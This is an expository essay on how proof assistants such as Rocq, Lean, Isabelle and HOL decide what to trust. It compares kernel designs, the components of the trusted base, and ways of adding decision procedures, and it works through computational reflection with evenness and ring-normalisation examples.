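# Computational reflection and the growth of trusted kernels in proof assistants

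## What a proof assistant asks its user to trust

People, and now AI systems, use a proof assistant to write mathematical proofs in a formal language that the program can check. Some of the theorems belong to pure mathematics, and others are about software or hardware, for example that a compiler never changes the meaning of the code it translates. Widely used systems include Rocq, Lean, Isabelle and the HOL family, which includes HOL4 and HOL Light. Rocq's developers finished renaming it from Coq with version 9.0 on 12 March 2025 (Rocq, 2025), so the name Coq still appears in most of the literature.

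Verifying software is laborious, but it can prevent bugs. The usual example is CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that a test generator found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC, 202 in LLVM, and none in the verified parts of CompCert.

A proof assistant is a large program and, like any large program, has bugs. The usual solution is to let only one small part, the kernel, accept proofs. The code around the kernel can then be as elaborate as its developers like. But the kernel has only a few simple rules, and a proof written out in those rules can take a long time to build and a lot of memory to store. Users therefore start from something they already trust and look for ways to make the kernel accept more, and faster, without accepting anything false. In computational reflection, they prove inside the system that a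 procedure is correct, then prove theorems by running it. They can also replace the kernel with another that comes with its own proof of correctness.

### From typed text to accepted theorem

Suppose a Lean user wants to prove that 2 + 2 = 4. She types a name for the theorem, its statement, and then `by rfl`. Here `rfl` is a tactic, a program that searches for or builds a proof. It is one of the simplest tactics, and it tries to prove the statement by reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

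Lean's reference manual describes what happens next. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then fills in details the user left out, including that 2 and 4 are natural numbers rather than, say, real numbers, and which addition the plus sign stands for. It also runs the tactic, which returns a proof term, a proof stored as data that a checker can reread. Here the term applies reflexivity to 2 + 2, so as written it proves only 2 + 2 = 2 + 2. The kernel works out which statement the term proves, compares it with the statement the user wanted, evaluates the parts that differ, and gets 4 for both. Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the table of accepted definitions and theorems, only after this check succeeds.

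Most of this machinery could be wrong without harm. Suppose `rfl` had a bug and returned the same sort of term for 2 + 2 = 5. The kernel would get 4 on one side and 5 on the other and reject the proof, and the user would only have lost some time. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives the real example of Aesop, a proof search tool for Lean. Part of Aesop is built around a data type that Lean's logic forbids but that Lean permits in code marked "unsafe". This does no harm, because the kernel checks the proofs Aesop finds like any others.

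If the elaborator produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. But the elaborator also translates the statement, and if it turned a typed 2 + 2 = 5 into 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. When Nowak (2025) asked on Lean's discussion forum whether elaboration counts as trusted code, Chris Bailey answered no, and Henrik Böving added that the elaborator could still mistranslate a statement.

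Users must also trust that every theorem reaches the kernel. Lean runs its users' metaprograms (code that builds or alters proofs and definitions) in the same process as everything else. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) showed that such code could add a false theorem to the environment without submitting it to the kernel. Several participants in the discussion declined to call this a flaw in Lean's logic, since the kernel had never checked the theorem. They settled on using an external checker, a separate program that rechecks the finished proofs.

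### Theorems as protected values

The two classical kernel designs differ in what they store. The older dispute about whether proofs are worth storing at all continues, but the designs arose from practical circumstances as much as from principle.

In the early 1970s, Robin Milner was building a prover called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) at Stanford. Dozens of researchers shared the machine, which could address little more than a megabyte, and stored proofs kept filling its memory. According to Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Milner solved this in the successor system at Edinburgh by having it perform the steps of a proof and then discard them, keeping only the theorem.

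To be safe, a proof assistant must ensure that only a proof can produce a theorem. Milner represented theorems as values of a protected type, `thm`, in the programming language ML. Only the functions that implement the logic's rules can create these values. One such rule takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns a = c, or raises an error if the middle terms do not match. Users may write any other code, but ML's type checker rejects code that tries to make a `thm` in another way. This is the LCF approach, which the HOL systems and Isabelle follow.

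Tactics are outside the protected type. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, explain that an LCF tactic takes a goal and returns a list of smaller goals, together with a function that should turn theorems for the smaller goals into a theorem for the original one. The function may fail to produce that theorem, but it cannot create one that has not been proved. The protected part can be tiny. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, puts that system's kernel at about 400 lines of code.

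### Proofs as stored terms

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn took the other approach with Automath, conceived in 1968. An Automath text is a sequence of lines, and nearly every line that advances the argument has the form of a definition, with a name, a content and a category, or type. For a theorem, the category is the statement and the content is its proof. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, describe how checking a line amounts to checking that the content has the stated type.

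This works because of an idea known as propositions as types, in which a statement is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for all x, P(x)" is a function that turns any x into a proof of P(x). Take three sets A, B and C, drawn from a larger set S, with a proof u that A is contained in B and a proof v that B is contained in C. Then u accepts an element x and a proof z that x lies in A, and returns a proof that x lies in B; v does the same from B to C. To prove that A is contained in C, feed the output of one to the other:

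λx : S. λz : (x ∈ A). v x (u x z)

That line, an example from Geuvers and Nederpelt, is the entire proof, and a program that can check types can check it. (The symbol λ introduces a function's argument.)

Rocq and Lean work the same way, except that their users rarely see the terms because tactics build them. Because the terms persist, other people can check them. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (2005), Barendregt and Wiedijk gave this property its usual formulation: a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". Someone who distrusts the original system can write their own checker and then needs to trust only that checker and the logic.

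Writers disagree about which systems meet the criterion. Paulson treats the LCF approach as an alternative to it, because a plain LCF system produces no proof that can be rechecked. Ringer and colleagues count Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light among the systems that meet it. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because LCF systems can be made to log their steps, and a version of HOL did so as early as 1993.

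### Equality by computation

The kernel accepted 2 + 2 = 4 because it could compute. In type theory the natural numbers are an inductive type: a type given by listing the ways to construct its elements. There are two ways here. Zero is a number, and if n is a number then so is its successor S(n). Nothing else is, so 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). A function on such a type needs one equation for each way of constructing an element, and addition has these two:

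n + 0 = n  
n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Applying the equations from left to right turns 2 + S(S(0)) into S(2 + S(0)), then S(S(2 + 0)), then S(S(2)), which is 4. Two expressions are definitionally equal if the kernel can reduce them to the same expression by such computation, and it then treats them as interchangeable without a written proof.

Some true equations do not hold by computation alone. With the definition above, n + 0 = n holds by computation for any n, but 0 + n = n does not, because addition is defined by recursion on its second argument, which here is the variable n. The user has to prove 0 + n = n by induction.

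Barendregt and Wiedijk use the name "Poincaré principle" for the policy of requiring no proof for equations that an algorithm can check. They concede that this policy somewhat strains the de Bruijn criterion, which calls for a small proof checker, because the checker must now contain an evaluator. HOL Light's kernel has no such policy. Proving 2 + 2 = 4 in HOL Light takes a chain of rule applications, which the system performs one by one and does not store.

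Computing inside the kernel can also take too long. The Automath checker of the 1970s sometimes bogged down while comparing two expressions, and de Bruijn dealt with this by adding a lemma by hand to connect them. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack 1997) gives an example with the Ackermann function, whose values grow extremely fast. Proving ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by evaluating ack(100) is hopeless, but the result follows at once from the easily proved lemma that n − n = 0 for every n.

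### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted theorem to be true. It extends well beyond the kernel.

1. The logic. If the rules permit a false conclusion, flawless code will still derive it. Somebody has to judge those rules, so their number matters: HOL has 8 primitive ones by the count of Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, whereas Pollack counted 108 in Nuprl, a system for constructive type theory, along with pages of side conditions.
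2. The axioms, which are statements taken without proof. Lean has three standard ones: a principle of choice, a rule that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule about quotients. The current manual of Lean recommends a command that prints the axioms behind any theorem. Unfinished proofs show up there too, because Lean records each gap as an axiom.
3. The kernel's code, which may fail to implement the logic.
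4. The compiler that translated the kernel into machine code. In an LCF system its type checker carries extra weight, since that is what stops other code from forging theorems.
5. The runtime: the operating system, memory management and libraries. Lean's kernel has an optional extension for arithmetic on numerals, and a checker that supports it will probably rely on a library for very large integers.
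6. The hardware. Pollack, who wanted belief in a machine-checked proof to rest on the same footing as belief in an ordinary one, admitted that he could not quite get there, because the machine's behaviour is a matter of physics.
7. The reading of the statement. The kernel can establish that a formula has a proof, but not that the formula says what its author meant.

A second checker, written by other people in another language, reduces the need to trust the kernel's code, the compiler and the runtime, because an invalid proof is then accepted only if both checkers share the error. Lean now ships with four kernels besides the official one. These kernels do not reduce the risk that the logic itself is unsound or that a user misreads the theorem's statement.

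Users can check the statement only by reading it. Pollack points out that this is manageable, because the reader can skip the proof and all its lemmas and needs only the statement, the assumptions, and the definitions that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. But those definitions can be many layers deep. In the discussion that Limperg started, Eric Wieser observed that a new definition of addition, hidden somewhere in a million lines, would let him prove 2 + 2 = 5. The theorem would be correct under that definition. Paulson considers wrong definitions the most important remaining worry, especially where the formulas describe something in the real world, such as a security protocol.

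### Consistency and soundness

The consistency and soundness of a logic are easily confused. A logic is consistent if it has no proof of False, the proposition from which every other follows. It is sound if everything it proves is true in the intended model, the structure its statements are supposed to describe, such as the natural numbers.

A sound logic is consistent, because False is true in no model, but a consistent logic can be unsound. For example, we can extend the usual axioms of arithmetic with a new axiom stating that the usual ones are inconsistent. If the usual axioms are consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot refute the new one, so the extended theory is also consistent, even though it proves a false statement about the natural numbers. A correct checker for this theory would never accept a proof of False, but it could still certify a false theorem.

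Harrison cites a pen-and-paper proof that HOL's primitive rules are sound, a stronger property than consistency. The proof uses a set-theoretic model due to Andy Pitts. Lean's manual states consistency, meaning that without axioms there is no closed term of type False, where a closed term is one that depends on no open assumptions. Mathematicians who use Lean's three standard axioms also need to know that those axioms do not introduce a contradiction, which the manual's statement does not cover.

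Both properties belong to the logic, and a program can still implement a good logic incorrectly. An error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is a soundness bug, even if the rules themselves are correct. In his later paper on HOL Light, Harrison therefore set out to show separately that the logic is correct and that the code implements it.

### The price of a small kernel

Despite the case for leaving the kernel alone, proofs that contain a lot of computation create pressure to extend it. One proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map in which neighbouring countries must differ, requires checks on 633 configurations, with millions of cases. If every step of such a computation has to become a step of logic, the proof is about as long as the computation. An LCF system must perform all those steps through its primitive rules, which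 takes time, and a system that stores proofs also needs space for them. Some kernels already build in a little computation. For example, ProofPower, a member of the HOL family, takes the addition of numerals as a primitive rule.

How much the slowness of the LCF approach matters in practice is debatable. In 1995 Harrison quoted several authors who considered it too slow for large applications, and noted that none of them had produced evidence. He wrote that few HOL users were held up by the speed of inference, because most of their time went into thinking of the proof. That was a fair description of ordinary proofs, but not of the proof of the four colour theorem. Two years later, Pollack sketched how type theory might handle that theorem. One would prove that a certain program tests numbers correctly, prove that the theorem follows if a particular finite set of numbers passes the test, and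 then run the program on those numbers.

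## Four ways to add a proof procedure

Pollack's plan, to prove a program correct and then run it, is one of four ways to give a proof assistant a new proof procedure. A user can also write a tactic that derives every step through the kernel, have an untrusted program find evidence and a simpler program check it, or just trust the procedure. Linear arithmetic is a good test case because people have tried all four on it.

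### Deciding linear arithmetic

Formulas of linear arithmetic compare sums of variables, and each variable may be multiplied by a constant but not by another variable. Over the integers, logicians call the theory Presburger arithmetic and also allow "d divides t" for a fixed number d. The theory has a decision procedure, a program that correctly determines whether any statement of the theory is true or false, including statements with "for all" and "there exists".

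Cooper's algorithm is one such procedure. It removes quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. Take the claim that some even integer x satisfies 2 < x and x < y. If any x works, we can keep lowering it by 2, and it stays even and below y, until one more step would take it to 2 or less. So if there is a solution at all, 3 or 4 is one. Since 3 is odd, the claim reduces to 4 < y, which has no quantifier. Once x appears without a coefficient, the general rule is that ∃x. P(x) holds exactly when at least one of these does:

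P₋∞(j) for some j from 1 to δ  
P(b + j) for some b in B and some j from 1 to δ

Here B contains the lower bounds on x (an equation x = t contributes t − 1), δ is the least common multiple of the divisors, and P₋∞ is what remains of P when x is a very large negative number. In the example, B is {2}, δ is 2 and P₋∞ is false. A related algorithm by Ferrante and Rackoff handles the real numbers by trying midpoints between bounds.

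### What each way costs

To write Cooper's algorithm as a tactic, a developer first proves the rule above as a general theorem, with assumptions that tie P₋∞, B and δ to P. The developer also proves a lemma for each way of building a formula, such as "and" or x < t. For each goal, the tactic takes the formula apart, applies the matching lemmas and combines the results using the kernel's rules. The trusted base does not grow, but the kernel goes through much the same argument for every formula. A tactic can also fail because the theorems it tries to combine don't match exactly. *Proof Synthesis and Reflection for Linear Arithmetic* (Chaieb and Nipkow, 2008) gives the example of a tactic that has proved 0 < x + 0 and tries to use it with the theorem "0 < x implies 0 < 2x". The step fails because 0 < x + 0 is not literally 0 < x. Such bugs can stay in the code for a long time because ML's type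 checker does not catch them.

Certificates work well for inequalities without quantifiers. Suppose a goal's hypotheses are x + 2y ≤ 4, 3 ≤ x and 1 ≤ y. A solver can show that they contradict each other by returning the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding the results gives 5 ≤ 4. By Farkas's lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no real solution. Chaieb and Nipkow consider the technique very efficient, but it cannot eliminate quantifiers and it misses some facts about integers. For example, 2x = 1 has no integer solution, but no multipliers can refute it, because x = 1/2 is a real solution. If an ordinary tactic does the multiplying and adding, the trusted base stays the same. A faster checker outside the kernel would have to be proved correct or trusted by the user.

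With computational reflection, the developer writes Cooper's algorithm as a function inside the logic and proves once that it is sound. On each use, the system translates the goal into data and runs the function on it. Rocq and Lean can run the function in the kernel, as part of checking definitional equality. Isabelle can translate the function into ML and run the ML code, which adds the translator to the trusted base.

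The method that takes the least work is to trust the procedure outright. In June 2004 Isabelle's developers added an oracle for Presburger arithmetic, an external procedure whose answers the system accepts without a proof. The code in Isabelle's *Oracle corrected* (2004) returns a result only if the user has set a flag named `quick_and_dirty`. The result states that the formula equals whatever the algorithm computed from it. A user could get the same effect by assuming the answer as an axiom. A developer could also put the procedure into the kernel, but then every user has to trust it. Harrison warns that extensions that look obviously sound often turn out not to be, but he does not consider the policy disreputable. Someone who mainly wants to find mistakes in a design may find them sooner with fast, unproved tools, and he cites a hybrid of HOL and a model checker (a program that searches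 the possible states of a circuit) built for such work.

Developers also mix the methods. The change history of Chaieb's *HOL/Decision_Procs/Cooper.thy* (2018) records that Isabelle later generated its Presburger oracle from a verified version of Cooper's algorithm. Baek's *Cooper's algorithm* (2018) offered two tactics for Lean. One proves everything, but Baek described it as "unusably slow". The other proves the elimination of quantifiers but trusts the evaluation of the resulting formula.

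| Way | Proved once | Cost of each use | Added to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic that derives every step | General lemmas | Every inference, through the kernel | Nothing |
| Untrusted solver with certificates | Lemmas behind the check, or a soundness theorem for the checker | The search, then a check that is usually short | Nothing if the check goes through the kernel; otherwise the checker, or whatever runs a verified one |
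| Verified procedure | A soundness theorem for the whole procedure | Translating the goal and running the procedure | Whatever runs it, unless the kernel already does |
| Oracle, axiom or new kernel code | Nothing | Running the procedure, if there is one | The whole procedure, or the axiom |

### Keeping derivation affordable

The HOL systems and Isabelle mostly use tactics that derive every step. In his 1995 survey, Harrison describes how careful programming keeps this practical.

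One technique is to put as much of the argument as possible into a general theorem. Suppose a user often has to prove that several polynomials are positive throughout an interval. In HOL, the user can represent polynomials as lists of coefficients and prove once that the polynomials in any finite list are all positive on the interval exactly when they are all positive at its midpoint and none has a zero inside it. Each later use takes a few steps to fill in the particular polynomials.

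Another way is to search for a proof outside the kernel. An automatic prover may search millions of formulas before it finds a contradiction, but the path to the contradiction is usually short, and only that path has to become a derivation. Similarly, factoring a polynomial or finding an antiderivative is hard, but the answer can be checked by multiplying or differentiating. Harrison and Laurent Théry therefore linked HOL to the computer algebra system Maple, which supplied answers for HOL to check.

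A system can also store small theorems that it would otherwise prove repeatedly. Richard Boulton proposed "lazy theorems", which postpone the inference until someone needs the result. The way a system compares terms also affects its speed. To apply a lemma to a large expression, the kernel must check that two copies of the expression match. This is quick if both copies are the same object in memory and the kernel checks for that first. In 1995, HOL's kernel mostly did not check for that first.

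To see how bad the slowdown could get, Harrison chose binary decision diagrams, which seemed badly suited to derivation. These are compact graphs of Boolean functions, widely used in hardware verification, and their speed comes from shared data structures. His version, which derived every step in HOL, ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation in ML, which he called significant but not outrageous. He expected arithmetic on large numbers to do much worse, since HOL has to derive sums that a processor computes directly.

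### Harrison's case against reflection

These results led Harrison to doubt that computational reflection was a practical necessity. He thought its advocates' usual examples were weak. One is an equation between two sums with the same terms in a different order. A verified procedure only has to compare the two collections of terms, while a derivation has to rearrange one sum step by step. But the comparison takes at least on the order of n log n steps for n terms, even if the program can sort them, and a well-written derivation needs only a constant factor more. Some provable statements are known to have no proof of feasible length, but Harrison argued that nobody had met one in ordinary mathematics or verification, and that a system with reflection would have infeasible statements of its own.

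He also thought reflection would be worthwhile only for procedures that run as real programs, and the fastest of those use arrays and pointers, which functions inside the logic lack. Proving such a program correct would require a formal account of its programming language, which few languages had. Existing systems instead proved a mathematical function correct and then ran a program that looked like it.

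NQTHM was the one major prover that had put reflection to practical use. Its developers, Robert Boyer and J Moore, verified a procedure that cancels equal terms on the two sides of an equation, and the correctness proof took one of them a day. For the real code, they wrote an addition function that failed when integers grew too large, because their version of Lisp silently wrapped them round. But Harrison judged that an ordinary derived rule would have been fast enough for this job, and he wrote that the slowdown from deriving every step "seldom separates tractability from intractability". He also reported that NQTHM's users seldom used the reflection facility, and added that it would be hard for a system to use reflection and still produce a proof log for another program to check.

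### The same procedures, built twice

Chaieb and Nipkow made the comparison that Harrison had found missing. They implemented Cooper's algorithm and Ferrante and Rackoff's algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, each once as a tactic and once as a verified function. The verified functions work on a data type of formulas, and a separate function gives the meaning of each formula. The main theorem is that the output has no quantifiers and the same meaning as the input. The tactic derives facts such as the relation between P and P₋∞ again for every formula, but for the verified functions Chaieb and Nipkow proved these facts once, by induction over all formulas. Isabelle's code generator then turns the functions into an ML program.

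The test set had 99 formulas about integers and 45 about real numbers, with up to five quantifiers each. Some came from the literature and others from goals in Isabelle developments.

| | Tactic | Verified procedure | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers (Cooper) | 463 s | 3.48 s | 133 |
| Reals (Ferrante and Rackoff) | 378 s | 5.96 s | 63 |

For the integers, the time per formula fell from almost five seconds to a few hundredths of a second. Harrison could still call that a constant factor, since the speedups for formulas with one to five quantifiers were 20, 50, 400, 103 and 50, and so did not grow steadily. But a user notices the difference, especially if other tactics call the procedure many times. These procedures also use no arrays or pointers, so reflection can help without the kind of code Harrison thought it needed. The exact ratios matter less, because Chaieb and Nipkow deliberately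 left both versions unoptimised. In an earlier paper, *Verifying and reflecting quantifier elimination for Presburger arithmetic* (2005), they reported a factor of 200 for Cooper's algorithm and found the verified procedure as fast as one written by hand in ML.

Harrison's worry about the step from mathematical function to running program still applies, because the speed comes from running generated ML code. Chaieb and Nipkow note that evaluating the same functions by rewriting inside the prover would usually be far too slow, so users have to trust the code generator, and they get no proof term. But the verified procedures avoid the problem of theorems failing to fit together at run time, and Chaieb and Nipkow found them easier to modify than tactics. The extra work was in formalising things the tactics could take for granted, such as simplifying linear terms.

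### Arithmetic inside the kernel's equality

A user still has to call a tactic or a verified procedure. Blanqui, Jouannaud and Strub (2007), in *Building Decision Procedures in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions*, proposed to make linear arithmetic part of definitional equality, so that the kernel applies it whenever it compares two expressions. (The calculus in the title is the logic of Rocq.)

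Their best argument comes from types that contain numbers. Let `list n` be the type of lists of length n, and let l and l′ be lists of lengths n and m. Joining l and l′ and reversing the result should give the reverse of l′ followed by the reverse of l. But the first has type `list (n + m)` and the second has type `list (m + n)`. When n and m are variables, the kernel cannot compute these types to the same expression, so Rocq rejects the statement before anyone can try to prove it. A tactic can prove n + m = m + n, but the user then has to work that proof into definitions and statements by hand. Blanqui, Jouannaud and Strub report in *From Formal Proofs to Mathematical Proofs* (2008) that defining the reverse function for such a type took them a day in Coq, whereas the obvious definition works when arithmetic is built in.

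In their design, the type checker collects equations from the user's hypotheses and passes them to the decision procedure along with the question. It first replaces every part that is not arithmetic with a variable, using the same variable for parts already known to be equal. But hypotheses can contradict each other. Suppose they imply 0 = 1, and a function on numbers returns one type for 0 and another for 1. The kernel would then treat the two types as the same. If one is the type of numbers and the other the type of functions on numbers, it would accept a function applied to itself, and evaluation might never end. Blanqui and colleagues therefore restrict the use of arithmetic in places where a number can select a type. They prove that, with these restrictions, the logic is consistent and type checking remains decidable. Jouannaud and Strub, in *Coq without Type Casts*, later completed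 the theory of CoqMT, an implementation of the idea, by proving that evaluation always ends and that its order does not affect the result.

This makes the kernel more complex. Blanqui and colleagues recall that Coq's Presburger tactic took a long time to get right, and consider it unrealistic to put such code into a kernel without a correctness proof. They would keep the procedure outside the kernel, have it return a certificate, and add a small certificate checker to the kernel. Each further theory would need another checker. They also planned a first prototype that would neither produce nor check certificates, which amounts to an oracle inside the kernel's equality test. An external proof checker would have to support the same theories, or it would reject valid proofs.

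### Choosing

It makes sense to start with a tactic that derives every step, and to measure where it spends its time. If it spends most of its time searching, an untrusted program can do the search and the proof assistant can check the answer. If the derivation itself is slow and there is no short certificate, as with quantifier elimination, a verified procedure is worth the effort when people will use it often. Its users should first find out what will run it, because that is what they will be trusting.

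Oracles are best kept for exploration. Isabelle and HOL4 record which oracles a theorem depends on, so a user can try out a design quickly and replace the unproved steps later. When outsiders need to recheck the result, derivations and certificates are easier to hand over than a verified procedure, which the outsiders' checker would have to be able to run. Changing the kernel's equality is hard to justify for speed alone, because it affects every user, including those who never need the procedure. The better reason is that, as in the list example, users cannot state the theorem in its natural form without the change.

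## How a proof by computation is built

A developer who has settled on a verified procedure first defines a data type whose elements stand for goals, and a function `meaning` that turns each element back into the statement it stands for. She then writes the procedure itself, here a function `check` that returns true or false, and proves the soundness theorem:

for every g, if `check g` = true, then `meaning g` holds

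To use the procedure on a particular goal, a tactic first finds the element g that represents the goal, a step called reification. It then applies the theorem to g, which leaves the equation `check g` = true. The kernel verifies this equation by evaluating `check g`.

### Proving that 1000 is even

The usual first example is a proof that a number is even. Two rules define evenness: zero is even, and if n is even, so is n + 2. The number itself can serve as the datum, with "n is even" as its meaning, so this example does not yet need reification.

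A direct proof that 1000 is even starts from zero and applies the second rule 500 times. Each application must include the n it starts from, so the proof term contains the numbers 0, 2, 4, up to 998. In unary notation (successor symbols in front of a zero), these numbers take 249,500 successor symbols. The proof for 2000 takes 999,000. A user may not notice, because Rocq hides these numbers when it prints the proof. For that reason, the printed proof for 256 in *Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a chapter of a Coq textbook, looks linear in size.

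The numbers overlap heavily (998 is 996 with two more successors), so a system could store the common parts once and keep the proof short. But Gross, Erbsen and Chlipala report in *Reification by Parametricity* that Coq did not do this, and argue that tactics which rely on such sharing are harder to debug.

The reflective proof uses this function:

check 0 = true  
check 1 = false  
check (n + 2) = check n

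Its soundness theorem states that n is even whenever `check n` = true, and the proof follows the three equations. Zero is even by the first rule. For 1, the assumption would be false = true, which is impossible, so there is nothing to prove. For n + 2, `check (n + 2)` reduces to `check n`, so n is even by the induction hypothesis, and the second rule then makes n + 2 even. The whole proof for 1000 is now

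soundness 1000 (refl true)

where `refl true` is the proof that true = true. The theorem needs a proof of `check 1000` = true. The kernel evaluates `check 1000`, using the third equation 500 times and the first one once, gets true, and accepts. The term contains 1000 successor symbols instead of 249,500. For the number 2000, Gross and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds for the direct proof and 0.004 seconds for the reflective one.

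If the developer had mistakenly written `check 1` = true, she would have to show that 1 is even to prove soundness. Neither rule allows this, so she would find the bug before anyone could use the procedure. A checker that wrongly returns false is still sound. One that returned false for every number would be very easy to prove sound, but it would never prove anything. When the real checker returns false, as it does for 255, the kernel rejects the proof because false does not match true, and the user can try something else.

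If a developer also proves the converse, that `check n` = true whenever n is even, then a result of false proves that n is not even. When Amin (2025) posted the evenness example on Lean's discussion forum in *Proof by reflection*, Kyle Miller showed how to connect it to Lean's `decide` tactic. That tactic requires both directions, so it can also prove that 101 is not even.

### Why the goal has to become data

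This checker removes two successors at a time, so the kernel has to work through the whole number in unary. Gross and colleagues needed a little over three minutes to prove this way that a product of nine tens is even, which a person would see just by noticing that 10 is even.

No improvement to `check` can exploit this as long as its input is a number. A function in the logic must return equal results for equal inputs, and 10 · 10 equals 100, so `check` cannot distinguish them. For the same reason, no function in the logic can do the reification. If it returned a product for 10 · 10 and a plain numeral for 100, then the equation 10 · 10 = 100 would prove these two different pieces of data equal. Functions in Rocq's logic also cannot take a proposition apart, for example to test whether it is an "and" or an "or".

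So reification happens outside the logic, in a tactic or plugin that can read the goal's syntax. The data type that Gross and colleagues use has expressions for zero, successors and products. Its meaning function turns an expression back into a number, and its checker follows the rules a person would use:

check zero = true  
check (succ e) = not (check e)  
check (mul e₁ e₂) = check e₁ or check e₂

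The soundness theorem now states that `meaning e` is even whenever `check e = true`. With this version, the proof for nine tens is instant.

The reifier has no correctness proof and does not need one, because the kernel checks its output. The theorem shows only that `meaning e` is even, and the kernel accepts this as a proof of the user's goal only if `meaning e` is definitionally equal to the number in the goal. Suppose a faulty reifier turns 3 · 5 into the data for 3 · 10. The checker returns true, and the theorem correctly proves that 3 · 10 is even, but the kernel compares this with the user's 3 · 5 and rejects the proof. In his lecture slides *Proof Assistants*, Melquiond (2011) notes that a reflective proof can fail either because the user asked too much and `check g` evaluates to false, or because the reifier made a mistake and the meaning of g differs from the goal.

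### A ring identity

Rocq's `ring` tactic uses the same construction, with variables added, to prove equations that follow from the laws of addition and multiplication, such as (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² over the integers.

To collect like terms, the procedure must recognise that two occurrences of x are the same variable. It could not do this if the data contained x itself, because x is an unknown and a comparison of two unknowns does not evaluate to true or false. (The same difficulty would stop a simple logic checker from proving "P implies P".) The reifier therefore numbers the variables and stores them in a list, the environment. Here the environment is [x, y]. With the constructor names from the reference manual of the Rocq Prover, the two sides of the equation become

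left = `PEpow (PEadd (PEX 1) (PEX 2)) 2`  
right = `PEadd (PEadd (PEpow (PEX 1) 2) (PEmul (PEmul (PEc 2) (PEX 1)) (PEX 2))) (PEpow (PEX 2) 2)`

where `PEX 1` is the first variable and `PEc 2` is the constant 2. The meaning function, `PEeval`, takes an environment and an expression, and `PEeval [x, y] left` evaluates to (x + y)².

A function called `norm` then brings each expression into a normal form. It treats the expression as a polynomial in the first variable, with coefficients that may contain the other variables, and factors out the first variable as often as it can. Both sides of the equation end up as (x + 2y)·x + y². On the left, `norm` gets there by multiplying x + y by itself and adding up the two xy terms. Normal forms have their own data type, in which this one is

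`PX (PX (Pc 1) 1 (PX (Pc 2) 1 (Pc 0))) 1 (PX (Pc 1) 2 (Pc 0))`

Here `PX P n Q` means P times the nth power of the first variable, plus Q, where the variables in Q are numbered starting from the second one. So `PX (Pc 2) 1 (Pc 0)` is 2y, the bracketed expression around it is x + 2y, and the last bracketed expression is y².

The soundness theorem for `norm` is that normalising never changes the value:

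for every environment l and expression e, `PEeval l e` = `Pphi_dev l (norm e)`

where `Pphi_dev` gives the meaning of a normal form. If two expressions have the same normal form, applying this theorem to each of them shows that they are equal in every environment. The kernel therefore evaluates a true-or-false comparison of `norm left` and `norm right`, gets true, and checks that the resulting equation, with [x, y] as the environment, is the one the user wanted. Melquiond prints the script that `ring` generates for (x + y)(x − y) = x² − y². It contains the list of variables, the two reified expressions, one lemma and one evaluation.

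Because the theorem holds for every environment, the entries can be any expressions of the right type. In the manual's example, they include f(5) and an if-then-else expression. This flexibility also makes `ring` incomplete. If f is a constant function, then f(5) = f(3) is true, but `ring` treats the two sides as unrelated variables and fails to prove it.

Some procedures return more than true or false. Malecha, Chlipala and colleagues (2013) begin *MirrorShard* with one that compares two expressions and returns the equations it could not settle. Given f(a, g(b)) = f(c, g(h(a))), it returns a = c and b = h(a), and its soundness theorem states that the original equation holds if the returned ones do. They built much larger procedures in this style to verify programs that use pointers. These scaled substantially better than proof-generating tactics, although the goals from well-structured programs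 might be too small to show the difference clearly.

### Early versions

The idea is older than Rocq and Lean. Amin credits its first appearance to FOL, a proof system from the late 1970s. In 1981 Boyer and Moore published the method behind NQTHM's verified cancellation procedure, and called such procedures metafunctions. The developers of Nuprl worked out in 1990 how its type theory could represent its own proofs. (Logicians also speak of reflection principles, which state that whatever a theory proves is true. That is a different idea.)

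According to the Rocq Prover manual, Samuel Boutin's first Coq tactic for ring equations worked by rewriting, and every rewriting step copied the whole surrounding expression into the proof term. After hundreds of steps, the terms were too big for Coq's type checker. Boutin therefore brought reflection to Coq, and the reflective version he published in 1997 avoided this problem. The proof terms of the later `ring` tactic grow only linearly with the number of additions and multiplications.

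Reflection also made calculating with numbers easier. The old tactic recognized only 0 and 1 as constants, so in 34 + 2x − x + 12 it treated 34, 2 and 12 as variables and could not simplify the expression to x + 46. Grégoire and Mahboubi later replaced the algorithms with faster ones, which could prove equations that could not be proved before (*Proving Equalities in a Commutative Ring Done Right in Coq*, 2005). The manual does not recommend reflection for tactics that search for a long time and then produce a short proof, because reflection would make them slower.

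### When evaluation gets stuck

A reflective proof works only if the kernel can evaluate `check g` all the way to true. In Rocq, a common obstacle is an opaque definition, which the evaluator will not unfold. Ending a proof with the command `Qed` makes it opaque. This is sensible for most theorems, because later proofs need only the statement, but people also use proof scripts to build functions. A blog post from Inria, the French computer science institute, gives the example of a function that decides whether two numbers are equal. If its script ends with `Qed`, Rocq returns the comparison of 2 with 2 unevaluated, whereas ending the script with `Defined` lets Rocq compute the answer.

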